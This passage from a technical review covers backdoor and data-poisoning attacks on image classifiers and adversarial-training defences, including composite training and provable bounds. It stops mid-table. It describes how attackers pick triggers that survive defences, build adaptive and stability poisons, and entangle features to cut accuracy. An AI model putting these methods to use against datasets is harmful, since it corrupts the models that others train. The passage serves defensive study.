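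The two groups disagree about blended triggers. Pu and colleagues found that most images with a picture blended in resisted perturbation, while Zhao and Wressnegger found them as fragile as clean images. The two groups used different blend ratios (0.2 and 0.1, respectively) and different perturbations, so both results may be right. Pu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned images resist perturbation, but it covers the limit in which there are as many poisoned images as clean ones, far from the 5% in their experiments.

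## Patch triggers and whole-image triggers: why the type and size of the perturbation decide

The experiments in which adversarial training strengthened patch backdoors mostly used L∞-bounded perturbations and a single bound for each dataset. Gao and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on both choices. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned images repeatedly, varying the trigger, the type of perturbation or the bound each time. They published the results in a 2022 preprint and a 2023 journal article, which used more triggers and larger bounds for their final defence.

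The preprint compares four types of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two limit the size of the perturbation, one in the L∞ norm (with bounds from 4/255 to 16/255) and the other in the L2 norm (from about 0.25 to 2). Spatial training moves pixels instead of changing their colours. Perceptual training limits how much a perturbation alters a network's internal activations, which roughly approximates how different two images look to a person.

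### Patches

In their main patch experiment, Gao and colleagues put a 3 by 3 checkerboard on 250 CIFAR-10 training images, 5% of the target class, and kept the labels correct. The patch became more effective as the L∞ bound grew up to 12/255, where it succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255 the success rate dropped to almost zero, but clean accuracy also dropped to about 70%. Both versions of the study report these figures.

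Gao and colleagues therefore call the earlier finding incomplete, because it came from bounds in the range where the patch gains strength. The larger bound is still impractical, since an ordinary ResNet-18 classifies almost 95% of these images correctly and few developers would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy to remove a backdoor they may not have.

Spatial adversarial training reduced accuracy much less. Its inner attack, StAdv, gives every pixel a small displacement and takes the pixel's new colour from the displaced point in the original image. Unlike WaNet, which uses a fixed warp, StAdv searches for new displacements for each image at every training step to raise the loss. The bound limits the largest displacement.

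The next table comes from the preprint and compares spatial adversarial training with random displacements, which need no search.

| Training on data with a 3×3 patch | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Spatial adversarial, bound 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Random displacement, strength 0.05 | 89.73% | 77.17% |
| Random displacement, strength 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
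| Random displacement, strength 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Random displacement, strength 0.2 | 63.92% | 14.23% |

At a clean accuracy of about 84%, the patch still worked on 45% of images after training with random displacement and on 3% after training with adversarial displacement. The patch succeeded every time after ordinary training, so this comparison probably used dirty labels. With clean labels, the success rate must have started below 100%, because it rose as the L∞ bound increased.

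Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial changes easily distort the patch. A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Image software commonly uses coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image. On that scale, a pixel in a 32-pixel-wide image is 0.0625 wide, so a bound of 0.025 would allow a shift of 0.4 pixels. A point between two pixels takes a mixture of their colours. If a checkerboard of one-pixel white (1) and black (0) squares shifts sideways by 0.4 pixels, each white square becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and each black square becomes 0.4, so the contrast falls from 1 to 0.2. Another shift of 0.4 pixels downwards leaves values of 0.52 and 0.48, almost the same grey. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 could only change the white squares to 0.97 and the black ones to 0.03.

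Blurring changes the rest of the photograph much less, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. But a checkerboard is the easiest pattern to blur. A larger patch of a single colour would lose only its edges, and the patches of different sizes in the study were all checkerboards.

The journal version tested patches from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels and several poisoning rates. Spatial training with a bound of 0.05 greatly reduced the attack success rate at every patch size. With clean labels, a bound of 0.025 or 0.05 was enough at every poisoning rate. With dirty labels, a bound of 0.075 worked in most cases but failed when 10% of the data was poisoned. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely alter so much of a dataset, although Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% in most of their tests.

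Spatial training also removed two more elaborate patch attacks. One places a pattern in all four corners and adds perturbations that make the pattern easier to learn. The other, the Trojan attack, computes its patch from a network's neurons.

Mixup, which averages two training images, and cutmix, which pastes a rectangle from one into another, take less computation than adversarial training but were less effective. In the journal version, both weakened clean-label patch attacks but did not stop dirty-label ones.

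### Whole-image triggers

Against whole-image triggers the ranking reversed. The main example mixed a Hello Kitty picture into 5% of the training images at a blend ratio of 0.1 and relabelled them. These are the preprint's results:

| Training on data with a blended trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| L∞ adversarial, bound 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
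| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 91.70% | 88.82% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.15 | 83.28% | 23.38% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

L∞ training at the smallest bound tested removed the backdoor almost completely and lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points. Random noise that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount left the backdoor working on more than half of the images. The journal version repeats the comparison with noise that moves every value up or down by exactly the bound. With a bound of 16/255, this noise gave about the same clean accuracy as L∞ training at 4/255, but the trigger still succeeded 30.96% of the time.

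Spatial training lowered the blended trigger's success rate only to about 80% in the preprint, and in the journal version even a bound of 0.1 could not remove the trigger. A faint picture made of broad, smooth shapes looks almost the same after each pixel moves slightly, so the network can still learn it.

The journal version also tests a sinusoidal trigger, a pattern of faint stripes across the whole image, in 1% of the training data. L∞ training removed this backdoor too, but only at a bound of 12/255, where clean accuracy was about 78%. Spatial training again failed to remove it. In the same kind of network, L∞ training at 12/255 can help the 3 by 3 patch backdoor, which remained fully effective.

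L∞, L2, spatial and perceptual training all removed WaNet, the weakest of the triggers. This is plausible because its faint warp consists of small displacements, which a spatial attack can undo, and changes pixel values only a little.

Gao and colleagues found the same division between patches and whole-image triggers on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of ImageNet, where the patch measured 10 by 10 pixels. One known exception is the faint trigger from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. It also survived adversarial training on a VGG16 network, where its success rate fell only from 90.10% to 85.78%.

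### The trigger's size and the bound

Adversarial training does not necessarily remove a trigger that fits inside the bound, as the sizes of these triggers show.

A 3 by 3 patch covers nine pixels, or 27 of the image's 3,072 values, and can change each by up to 1, which is about 32 times a bound of 8/255 and 16 times a bound of 16/255. A blend with a ratio of 0.1 changes every value, but by at most 0.1, or 25.5/255. If the blended picture and the photograph consisted of random, unrelated values, the average change would be a third of that, 8.5/255. The blend can change most values by well over 4/255, yet adversarial training with a bound of 4/255 removed it.

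The trigger's total size does not explain the results either. The L2 norm is at most √27 (about 5.2) for the patch and 0.1 × √3,072 (about 5.5) for the blend, so both maximums are about ten times an L2 bound of 0.5. Yet in the experiments, L2 training at a bound of 128/255 (about 0.5) removed the blend, while L2 training did not work satisfactorily against the patch.

A linear score helps to explain the difference. The calculation is only an illustration and does not come from Gao and colleagues. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the target class if its score is high. The trigger changes k values by an amount a each, in the direction that raises the score, and all k weights have the same size w. Then:

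score added by the trigger = k · w · a

score that an L∞ attack can take away on the same values = k · w · ε

share of the trigger cancelled = ε / a

The number of values k drops out, so the share depends only on how strongly the trigger changes each value it touches.

| Trigger | Change per value (a) | Cancelled at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 12/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, white on black | 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
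| Patch, white on mid-grey | 0.5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| 10% blend, largest possible change | 0.1 | 15.7% | 31.4% | 47.1% | 62.7% |
| 10% blend, average for random pictures | 0.033 | 47.1% | 94.1% | over 100% | over 100% |

As with the faint "X" that Manoj and Blum tested, the attack can also add part of the trigger to clean images of other classes, changing each value by up to ε. The difference between the attacked triggered and clean images that the model trains on therefore shrinks from a to a − 2ε per value. It disappears when ε reaches a/2, even though the trigger is then twice as large as the bound.

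For random pictures, half the average change is about 4.3/255 at a blend ratio of 0.1, 6.4/255 at 0.15 and 8.5/255 at 0.2. In the journal version, L∞ training at 8/255 almost removed the blended backdoor at ratios up to 0.15 and greatly weakened it at 0.2. The calculation gives the right order of magnitude, but its agreement with these results is partly luck, since neither Hello Kitty nor a photograph consists of random values.

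The linear picture also gives a rough estimate of the gap between an attack and random noise. If the classifier averages all 3,072 values, an attack at 4/255 shifts the average by the full 4/255, while random changes of 16/255 typically shift it by only (16/√3,072)/255, or about 0.3/255. In the experiments, random noise reduced the success rate more than this comparison implies, presumably because real networks also respond to local patterns.

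The linear explanation does not account for the patch result at the largest bound, 16/255. An L∞ attack of that size can remove at most an eighth of the contrast between a white patch and a mid-grey background, yet the backdoor disappeared. Gao and colleagues do not explain the sudden drop in the backdoor's success rate. A ResNet-18 trained at such a large bound may fit its training images so loosely that it never learns a pattern found in only 250 of them.

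The share of poisoned images also matters. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a trade-off between trigger strength α and the share of poisoned data π. In its linear models, the trigger works only by shifting the average of the poisoned images, and the success of the attack depends on the product πα². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success.

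The theory concerns ordinary training, but the rule can be applied roughly to whatever remains of a trigger after the inner attack. The attacker needs four times as many poisoned images if the inner attack cancels half of the trigger, but only about 7% more if it cancels 3%, as for a white patch on black at 8/255. This fits the result that spatial training stopped dirty-label patches at low poisoning rates but not at 10%.

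### Composite adversarial training

A developer who suspects poisoning does not usually know what the trigger looks like. Gao and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of training that worked. For each training image, composite adversarial training does the following:

1. Search for small pixel displacements that raise the loss, and apply them.
2. Starting from the displaced image, search for an L∞-bounded perturbation that raises the loss further, and add it.
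3. Update the network on the result, with the label that came with the image.

The preprint used very small bounds, 2/255 for the L∞ part and 0.025 for the spatial part. It tested the method on seven attacks (three with small patches, the four-corner patch attack, two blends and WaNet) and compared it with four other defences. The table shows averages over the seven attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 success rate |
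|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 75.89% | 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 60.29% | 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 61.80% | 20.80% |
| Noisy gradients (DPSGD) | 70.74% | 75.51% | 23.24% | 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 64.32% | 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 56.18% | 5.46% |

Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation repair a trained model using some clean images. DPSGD clips the gradient of each training example and adds noise. Anti-backdoor learning identifies suspicious images by their loss early in training, then makes the network unlearn them.

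Composite training had the lowest average attack success rate on both datasets, and none of the seven attacks stayed above 6% on CIFAR-10. Its results also varied much less between attacks. Anti-backdoor learning removed the four-corner attack completely on CIFAR-10, but a 2 by 2 checkerboard still succeeded 98.83% of the time. Part of that gap may exist because Gao and colleagues changed the loss threshold that anti-backdoor learning normally uses. On CIFAR-100, one attack, a blended random pattern, still succeeded 22.88% of the time against composite training.

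Composite training lowered clean accuracy by 12.81 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 19.71 on CIFAR-100, where the network lost about a quarter of its correct answers. On CIFAR-10, a developer with even a small set of trusted images might prefer neural attention distillation, which kept 6.6 points more accuracy and left an average attack success rate below 8%. Composite training has the advantage when no clean data exist, and it is also more effective on CIFAR-100.

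The method needs both L∞ and spatial training, because the patch backdoor survived L∞ training alone and the blend backdoor survived spatial training alone. Replacing the L∞ perturbations with L2 or perceptual ones made little difference. Combining L∞ and perceptual perturbations without spatial displacements removed the blend and WaNet backdoors but not the patch backdoors, because neither perturbation destroys a patch's shape.

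The journal version doubles both bounds, to 4/255 and 0.05, and recovers some accuracy by mixing random changes into the adversarial ones. For the L∞ part, the altered image is

x′ = x + β · u + (1 − β) · v

where u is the perturbation that the search finds, v is random noise of the same size, and β is the share of the adversarial part. In tests on each type of training separately, β = 0.9 raised clean accuracy by one or two percentage points and hardly changed the success rates. At β = 0.6 most of the protection was gone. The linear illustration gives a reason, since random changes largely cancel out. A bound of 4/255 with β = 0.6 then acts roughly like a bound of 2.4/255, too small to hide a 10% blend.

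With β = 0.8, composite training reduced the success rate of almost every attack on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. The exception was the sinusoidal trigger, which it weakened considerably but did not remove. This matches the earlier result that the sinusoidal stripes needed an L∞ bound of 12/255. Protection against patches was also incomplete when 5% or 10% of the images were poisoned, rather than the 1% used in the main test.

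Gao and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal activations. Poisoned images formed a separate cluster in ordinary networks but not in networks with composite training. This suggests that composite training prevented the network from learning the trigger as a separate feature, rather than just reducing its weight in the output.

### An attacker who knows about the training

An attacker who expects adversarial training can design the poison to withstand it, and the preprint's appendix describes such an adaptive attack. The trigger, such as a patch, never appears in the training data. Instead, the attacker adds small perturbations to 1% of the images, all from the target class, so that a network trained on the data will give the target label to any image with the trigger.

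Choosing these perturbations exactly would mean solving one optimisation problem inside another, because each change to the poison changes the trained network. Gao and colleagues instead used gradient matching, an approximation that adjusts the poisoned images until training on them changes the network's weights in the same direction as training on triggered images with the target label would. They ran 250 steps and retrained the attacker's own copy of the network adversarially along the way. They then trained the victim network either normally or adversarially with an L∞ bound of 8/255.

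| Largest change to poisoned images | Success rate, ordinary training | Success rate, L∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack failed against L∞ training even when the changes to the poisoned images were twice the bound. This is fairly weak evidence of security, because Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to how hard the optimisation problem is, and a better method might succeed. The attack was also only moderately effective against ordinary training. An attacker who faced L∞ training at 8/255 would do far better with a plain visible patch, which succeeded 99.9% of the time in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

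The experiment did not include composite training. An attacker who knew about that defence would want a trigger smooth enough that small pixel shifts do not blur it, and strong enough at each pixel that an L∞ perturbation cannot hide it. The sinusoidal stripes have some of these properties, and composite training handled them worse than any other trigger. A strong colour shift over the whole image would be another candidate.

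### Conflicts between types of perturbation

Since 2025, several groups have worked on training one model against many kinds of perturbation. They aim to resist adversarial examples, and they train on correctly labelled data without triggers. Their work is still relevant to composite training because it shows how protection against one kind of perturbation can weaken protection against another.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses this conflict for L^p-bounded perturbations and colour changes. For small changes, the damage an attack can do depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The damage from an L2 attack is proportional to the gradient's length, while the damage from a colour change depends only on the part of the gradient along the directions in which colours can shift. A model that ignores colour changes must therefore have a gradient perpendicular to those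 directions, but it must still respond enough to the direction u that separates the classes.

Suppose u has length 1 and lies at an angle of 30° to the colour directions, and the model's response along u must be 1. Without restrictions, the shortest gradient that achieves this points along u and has length 1. If the gradient must be perpendicular to the colour directions, only the perpendicular component of u contributes to the response. That component has length 1/2, so the gradient needs length 2, and an L2 attack of the same size can change the response twice as much. The same geometry applies to any other family of small changes, including pixel displacements, whose directions partly overlap with those that separate the classes.

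Xie and colleagues then trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with L∞, L2, colour and spatial attacks, and with an attack that changes an image while keeping it realistic. The table shows four of the methods they compared.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ attack | Under spatial attack | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the losses | 92.1% | 19.5% | 40.6% | 47.9% |
| RAMP | 94.0% | 19.6% | 36.4% | 40.1% |
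| MNG | 82.8% | 39.9% | 20.4% | 44.9% |
| TaFD | 93.5% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 53.6% |

MNG resisted the L∞ attack about twice as often as RAMP or simple averaging, but it resisted the spatial attack only about half as often as they did. TaFD reduces the conflict by using separate parts of the network for different perturbations. It sorts perturbed images by how coarse or fine their changes are, and a small classifier then chooses the filters for each input. TaFD's clean accuracy was almost as high as an ordinary network's, but its accuracy under the L∞ attack was lower than MNG's.

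The conflict can be asymmetrical. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a CIFAR-10 model already trained against L∞ perturbations, each on one of 21 attacks that included fog, blur and elastic distortion. Fine-tuning on an L^p attack improved resistance to most of the other kinds, but fine-tuning on most of the other kinds reduced resistance to L^p attacks.

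Their own method chooses one attack type for each training step, favouring types whose use has recently lowered the loss across all the types. In ten epochs it raised average robust accuracy from 33.51% to 51.79% and clean accuracy from 82.90% to 85.26%. It took about 2,400 seconds, whereas computing all 21 attacks at every step took about 47,000 seconds and gave similar robustness. Training against more kinds of change therefore does not always reduce clean accuracy further, at least when the starting model has already lost some in gaining L∞ robustness.

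Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* that a CIFAR-10 model trained against L2 perturbations resisted spatial attacks poorly, and that fine-tuning it on spatial attacks eroded its L2 robustness. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's output scores. They therefore penalized that movement, which raised accuracy under the worst of L2, spatial and colour attacks by 5.48% when new attacks were introduced one at a time.

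Even among L^p attacks, robustness under one norm conflicts with robustness under another. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a network from several specialised sets of layers, with a router that picks one for each input. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under the worst of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks was 2.37 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method tested.

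## Poisoned images that stay within the perturbation bound

The results so far are success rates for particular triggers in particular networks. For one kind of poisoning there is also a proof. It applies when every poisoned image lies within ε of its original and keeps its correct label. Lue Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training then limits how far any such poison can lower clean accuracy. (Lue Tao's group is not the one that developed MOTH and DECK.)

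### A bound on clean error

Let x be an original image with label y, and let x̂ = x + p be its poisoned copy, with ‖p‖ ≤ ε. The inner search of adversarial training considers every point within ε of x̂. The original is one of those points, because x = x̂ − p. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least as large as the loss on the original:

L(θ, x, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x̂ + δ, y)

Averaging both sides over all the data gives

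clean risk on the original data ≤ adversarial risk at bound ε on the poisoned data

Risk means average loss. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate, so a model with a worst-case error of 20% on poisoned data misclassifies at most 20% of clean images. The argument depends only on the size of the perturbation, and it holds even if the attacker alters every image. It also holds for any measure of distance, not only L^p norms.

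The theorem differs from practice in two ways. Its risks are averages over the whole data distribution, while training only lowers the loss on a finite sample. PGD may also miss the worst point in the ball, so the adversarial error a developer measures can be too low.

Robust accuracy needs a larger training bound. Suppose someone alters a clean test image by δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The result is x + δ = x̂ + (δ − p), and by the triangle inequality

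‖δ − p‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + ‖p‖ ≤ 2ε

Training at 2ε on the poisoned data therefore covers every test-time change of size ε. For example, if a pixel's value is 100 (on the 0–255 scale) and ε = 8, the poisoner can raise it to 108 and the test-time attacker can lower the original to 92. Training with a bound of 8 around 108 covers only 100 to 116, whereas a bound of 16 covers 92 to 124. The same group published this extension in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022).

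### Faint triggers, patches and changed labels

A backdoor attack succeeds when the model assigns the target class to x + t, a clean image x of another class with the trigger t added. If t is no larger than ε and the attacker adds it only to images of the target class, the images of all other classes stay clean. Adversarial training's search around each of those images covers x + t, so the attack success rate cannot exceed the model's worst-case error at ε on those classes. An attacker can weaken this protection by also subtracting the trigger from images of the other classes. Then x + t can be 2ε away from the image the model trained on, and the defender needs a bound of 2ε.

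The limit is loose. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network typically misclassifies about half of the images under a strong attack at 8/255, so the guarantee would allow a success rate of about 50%. In the earlier experiments, the success rates of faint whole-image triggers usually fell below 10%.

The inequality does not apply to images with a patch or a changed label. The search around a patched image never reaches the image without the patch, so low adversarial loss on the patched image does not guarantee low loss on the original. The label must also be unchanged because both sides of the inequality use the same y.

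Adversarial training can protect against backdoors even when the guarantee no longer holds. Gao and colleagues relabelled the images with the blended trigger, and adversarial training still removed the backdoor because the clean images of other classes contradicted the false labels.

The choice of perturbation ball can matter more than its size. In one dataset, each image has a handwritten digit stacked above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half predicts the label. Ordinary networks learn only the digits, so their accuracy falls to about 49% when the digits are randomized, which is about chance for two classes. Adversarial training with a bound of 0.3 on the whole image did not help. Lue Tao and colleagues instead allowed changes of up to 1 in the digit half and none in the photograph, and accuracy with random digits rose to between 88.6% and 91.2%. By the same reasoning, a developer could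 include a patch in the ball, but only if they knew exactly where it would appear.

### Six poisons that lower clean accuracy

Lue Tao and colleagues tested the theorem with poisons meant to make a model useless on clean data. They altered every CIFAR-10 training image within an L∞ bound of 8/255, kept the labels, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with the same bound. The table shows clean accuracy.

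| Poison | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Noise from a specially trained network | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| Perturbation towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Perturbation towards the correct class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
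| One pattern per class, towards the correct class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The last three poisons resemble faint, clean-label, whole-image triggers, with a different trigger for each class. After ordinary training, the network relied so heavily on these patterns that it did no better than guessing on images without them. Adversarial training brought accuracy back to within about two percentage points of its level on clean data. But adversarial training on unpoisoned data lowers accuracy by more than nine points.

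The best training bound was often smaller than the theorem requires. In L2 tests with poison of size 0.5, training with a bound of about 0.4 worked best against shared perturbations, and 0.25 worked best against those computed for each image. A bound of about 0.1 was enough to greatly weaken the random patterns. The theorem requires a larger bound because it covers the worst possible poison, and the poisons tested were not that strong.

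### Stability attacks: strengthening the non-robust features

A model that is accurate on clean images may still have little resistance to adversarial examples. Lue Tao and colleagues (2022) designed a poison, called a stability attack, to exploit the gap between training at ε and training at 2ε. It makes images easier to classify by strengthening their non-robust features, the fragile patterns that adversarial training normally discards.

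In the Gaussian model, adversarial training on clean data at a bound of 0.06 ignores the weak features, whose mean in class +1 is 0.03. The poisoner raises each weak feature in that class by 0.06, to a mean of 0.09. When the inner attack subtracts 0.06, the mean is 0.03, the same as in ordinary training on clean data. In a version of the model where the strong feature is also noisy, the best robust linear classifier on the poisoned data is provably the fragile one that ordinary training produces on clean data. The test data is not poisoned, so the weak features have a mean of 0.03 again, and an attack of 0.06 reverses its sign.

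In this model the smallest training bound that works is ε + η, here 0.09, which cancels the strengthened features completely. Any smaller bound leaves some weight on every weak feature. The general guarantee uses a bound of 2ε, which would be 0.12 here. Poisoning in the opposite direction does no harm in this model, because it gives the weak features a mean of −0.03, which the inner attack can easily cancel.

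The attack could also revive natural backdoors. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. A fixed pattern that lowers each weak feature by 0.06 then makes the classifier assign about 99% of class +1 inputs to class −1, even though the classifier was adversarially trained and the pattern never appeared in its training data. The 99% figure is calculated from the theoretical model. Lue Tao and colleagues measured resistance to adversarial examples, not to triggers.

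To poison real images, they first trained a network adversarially for ten epochs at the small bound of 2/255. They then altered every training image by up to 8/255 to lower that network's loss on the correct label. A slightly robust network worked better for this than an ordinary one. The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training images | Training bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
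|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Earlier poison (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Stability attack | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Stability attack | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The stability attack raised clean accuracy by almost six percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by more than 11. A developer who tested only on clean images would think the model had improved. The pattern was the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On SVHN, robust accuracy fell from 50.50% to 35.43%. The poison also transferred to five other network types.

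Adversarial training with a bound of 14/255, 1.75 times the poison's size, restored robust accuracy. Data augmentation helped less. Blurring the images, the best of the four kinds tested, brought robust accuracy to only 40.07%.

The attack needs control of most of the data. When 20% of the training images were poisoned, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% after training on clean data. With 60% poisoned it was 46.98%, and with all poisoned 37.61%. An attacker who can alter only 1% or 5% of a dataset, as in most backdoor experiments, would barely reduce robust accuracy this way. A company that publishes a dataset and wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it could alter every image.

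### Entangled features: lowering accuracy at an equal bound

The stability attack does not contradict the theorem, since clean accuracy went up. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attacked clean accuracy itself. Researchers had generally assumed that a poison could do little harm to an adversarially trained model if the training bound was at least as large as the poison's.

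Wen and colleagues' method makes images of different classes share features, so that the labels become harder to learn. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it takes the activations in a network's last layer before the output and averages them over each class to find its centre. One version pushes every image away from the centre of its own class, and another pulls each image towards the centre of the nearest other class. The instructions with their code are to train the reference network adversarially at a bound of 4/255, then generate perturbations of up to 8/255. Using a robust network matters because the poison has to alter features that the victim will still use after its own adversarial training.

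The poison lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31% with both bounds at 8/255. This was seven times the effect of earlier methods and equal to the loss from discarding 83% of the training data. Wen and colleagues report that the attack also works with larger training bounds, partly poisoned datasets and other types of network. A larger bound therefore does not remedy this attack, although it did remedy the stability attack. Both effects depend on which features the victim learns. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) confirm this in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, where they class entangled features among the poisons that have little effect on ordinary training.

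This result is consistent with the theorem, which limits clean error only to the adversarial error on the poisoned data, and that adversarial error can be large. Even without poison, the ResNet-18 in the stability experiments had a clean error of about 18% and an error of about 53% under AutoAttack. For such a model, the inequality guarantees a clean accuracy of only about 47%, while the actual accuracy is about 82%. A poison can therefore lower clean accuracy by much of that 35-point difference without violating the inequality.

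The defender's own perturbations add to the damage. The poisoner moves an image up to 8/255 towards another class, and the inner attack can move it another 8/255 the same way. The network then has to give the original label to an image up to 16/255 from where it started, which is hard to learn, so the adversarial error rises and the guarantee weakens. A larger training bound lets the attack move the image even further. In general, training with a bound smaller than the poison's perturbation gives no guarantee, while training with a much larger bound gives one that may be nearly useless.

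### Unlearnable data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on poisons within the bound mostly concerns unlearnable examples. These are images that their owner alters imperceptibly before publishing, so that a model trained on copies taken from the web performs badly. The owner adds the poison to protect their data, and adversarial training is a way to get around that protection.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses only linear classifiers to compute such perturbations, which makes them cheap. It gives the clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 models after adversarial training at four bounds:

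| Training bound | Clean images | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 58.23% |

The poison lowered accuracy by ten percentage points at the smallest bound and by less than two at 8/255. The 2ε guarantee can also reduce accuracy. In the column for clean images, doubling the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers accuracy by 20 points, and this loss occurs whether or not anyone has tampered with the data.

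Accuracy losses reported in this field often combine the harm from the poison with the accuracy normally lost to adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) found that adversarial training on its altered images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the originals. That implies a baseline of 96%, the level reached by ordinary training. Adversarial training on clean images would also have fallen short of 96%, so the poison caused only part of the gap.

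Other designs anticipate the defender's search. One approach from 2022, robust error-minimising noise, solves a nested problem:

min over ‖δᵤ‖ ≤ εᵤ of max over ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ of L(θ, x + δᵤ + δₐ, y)

Here δᵤ is the owner's noise and δₐ is the perturbation that adversarial training would add. The owner looks for noise that keeps the image easy to classify even after the defender adds δₐ. The stability attack similarly strengthens features so that some of their strength survives the perturbation.

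*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not confine its perturbations to a norm ball. It combines L∞-bounded noise with a colour shift, which adds a constant to the red, green and blue values of every image in a class and uses different constants for each class. Measures of visual similarity, rather than a norm, limit the shift. On average over seven defences, models trained on these images had lower test accuracy than models trained on images from 12 earlier schemes. The theorem offers no protection once the total change exceeds the training bound.

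### Training against simulated poisons

A developer can notice unlearnable data, because the finished model performs badly on a clean test. A backdoor gives no such warning, so the developer cannot adjust the training until the problem disappears. Geiping and colleagues, in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, responded by simulating the poisoning during training. Each training step replaces the usual adversarial examples with poisons made for the current network:

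1. Split the batch at random. With probability 0.75, an image goes into the "poison" part, and the rest serve as pretend targets.
2. Choose a false label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison part.
3. Alter the poison images within the bound so that training on them would push the network towards giving the targets the false label.
4. Train on both parts with their original labels.

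For the third step they used gradient matching, the same approximation as in Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack. An attacker, who has to estimate using a copy of the network, typically runs 250 iterations of it. The defender can manage with five because the actual network is available.

The clearest test on a backdoor used a hidden-trigger attack, which makes small changes to the training images so that a patch triggers the backdoor at test time, although the patch never appears in the training data. The victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The attack's success rate fell from 55.59% to 24.78% when the defense simulated the same attack, and to 3.32% when it simulated a different one, gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues consider the strongest attack.

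They also compared the method with ordinary adversarial training. In this test the attacker altered 1% of the images by up to 16/255 so that the network would misclassify one particular picture, rather than any picture with a trigger.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |
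| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 70% | 89.83% |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters of each batch | 10% | 88.64% |
| Spectral signatures (deletes suspicious images) | 0% | 92.09% |

Training on simulated poisons kept almost 11 points more accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255. The difference between 5% and 10% is one trial out of 20, too small to rank the two. Deleting suspicious images worked best here, but the poisoned images in this attack cluster tightly around the target, which makes them easy to find.

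Patches needed a separate procedure. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 by 4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. During training they pasted their own patches onto the images and compared several ways of choosing those patches.

| Patches pasted during training | Success, checkerboard | Success, logo | Clean accuracy |
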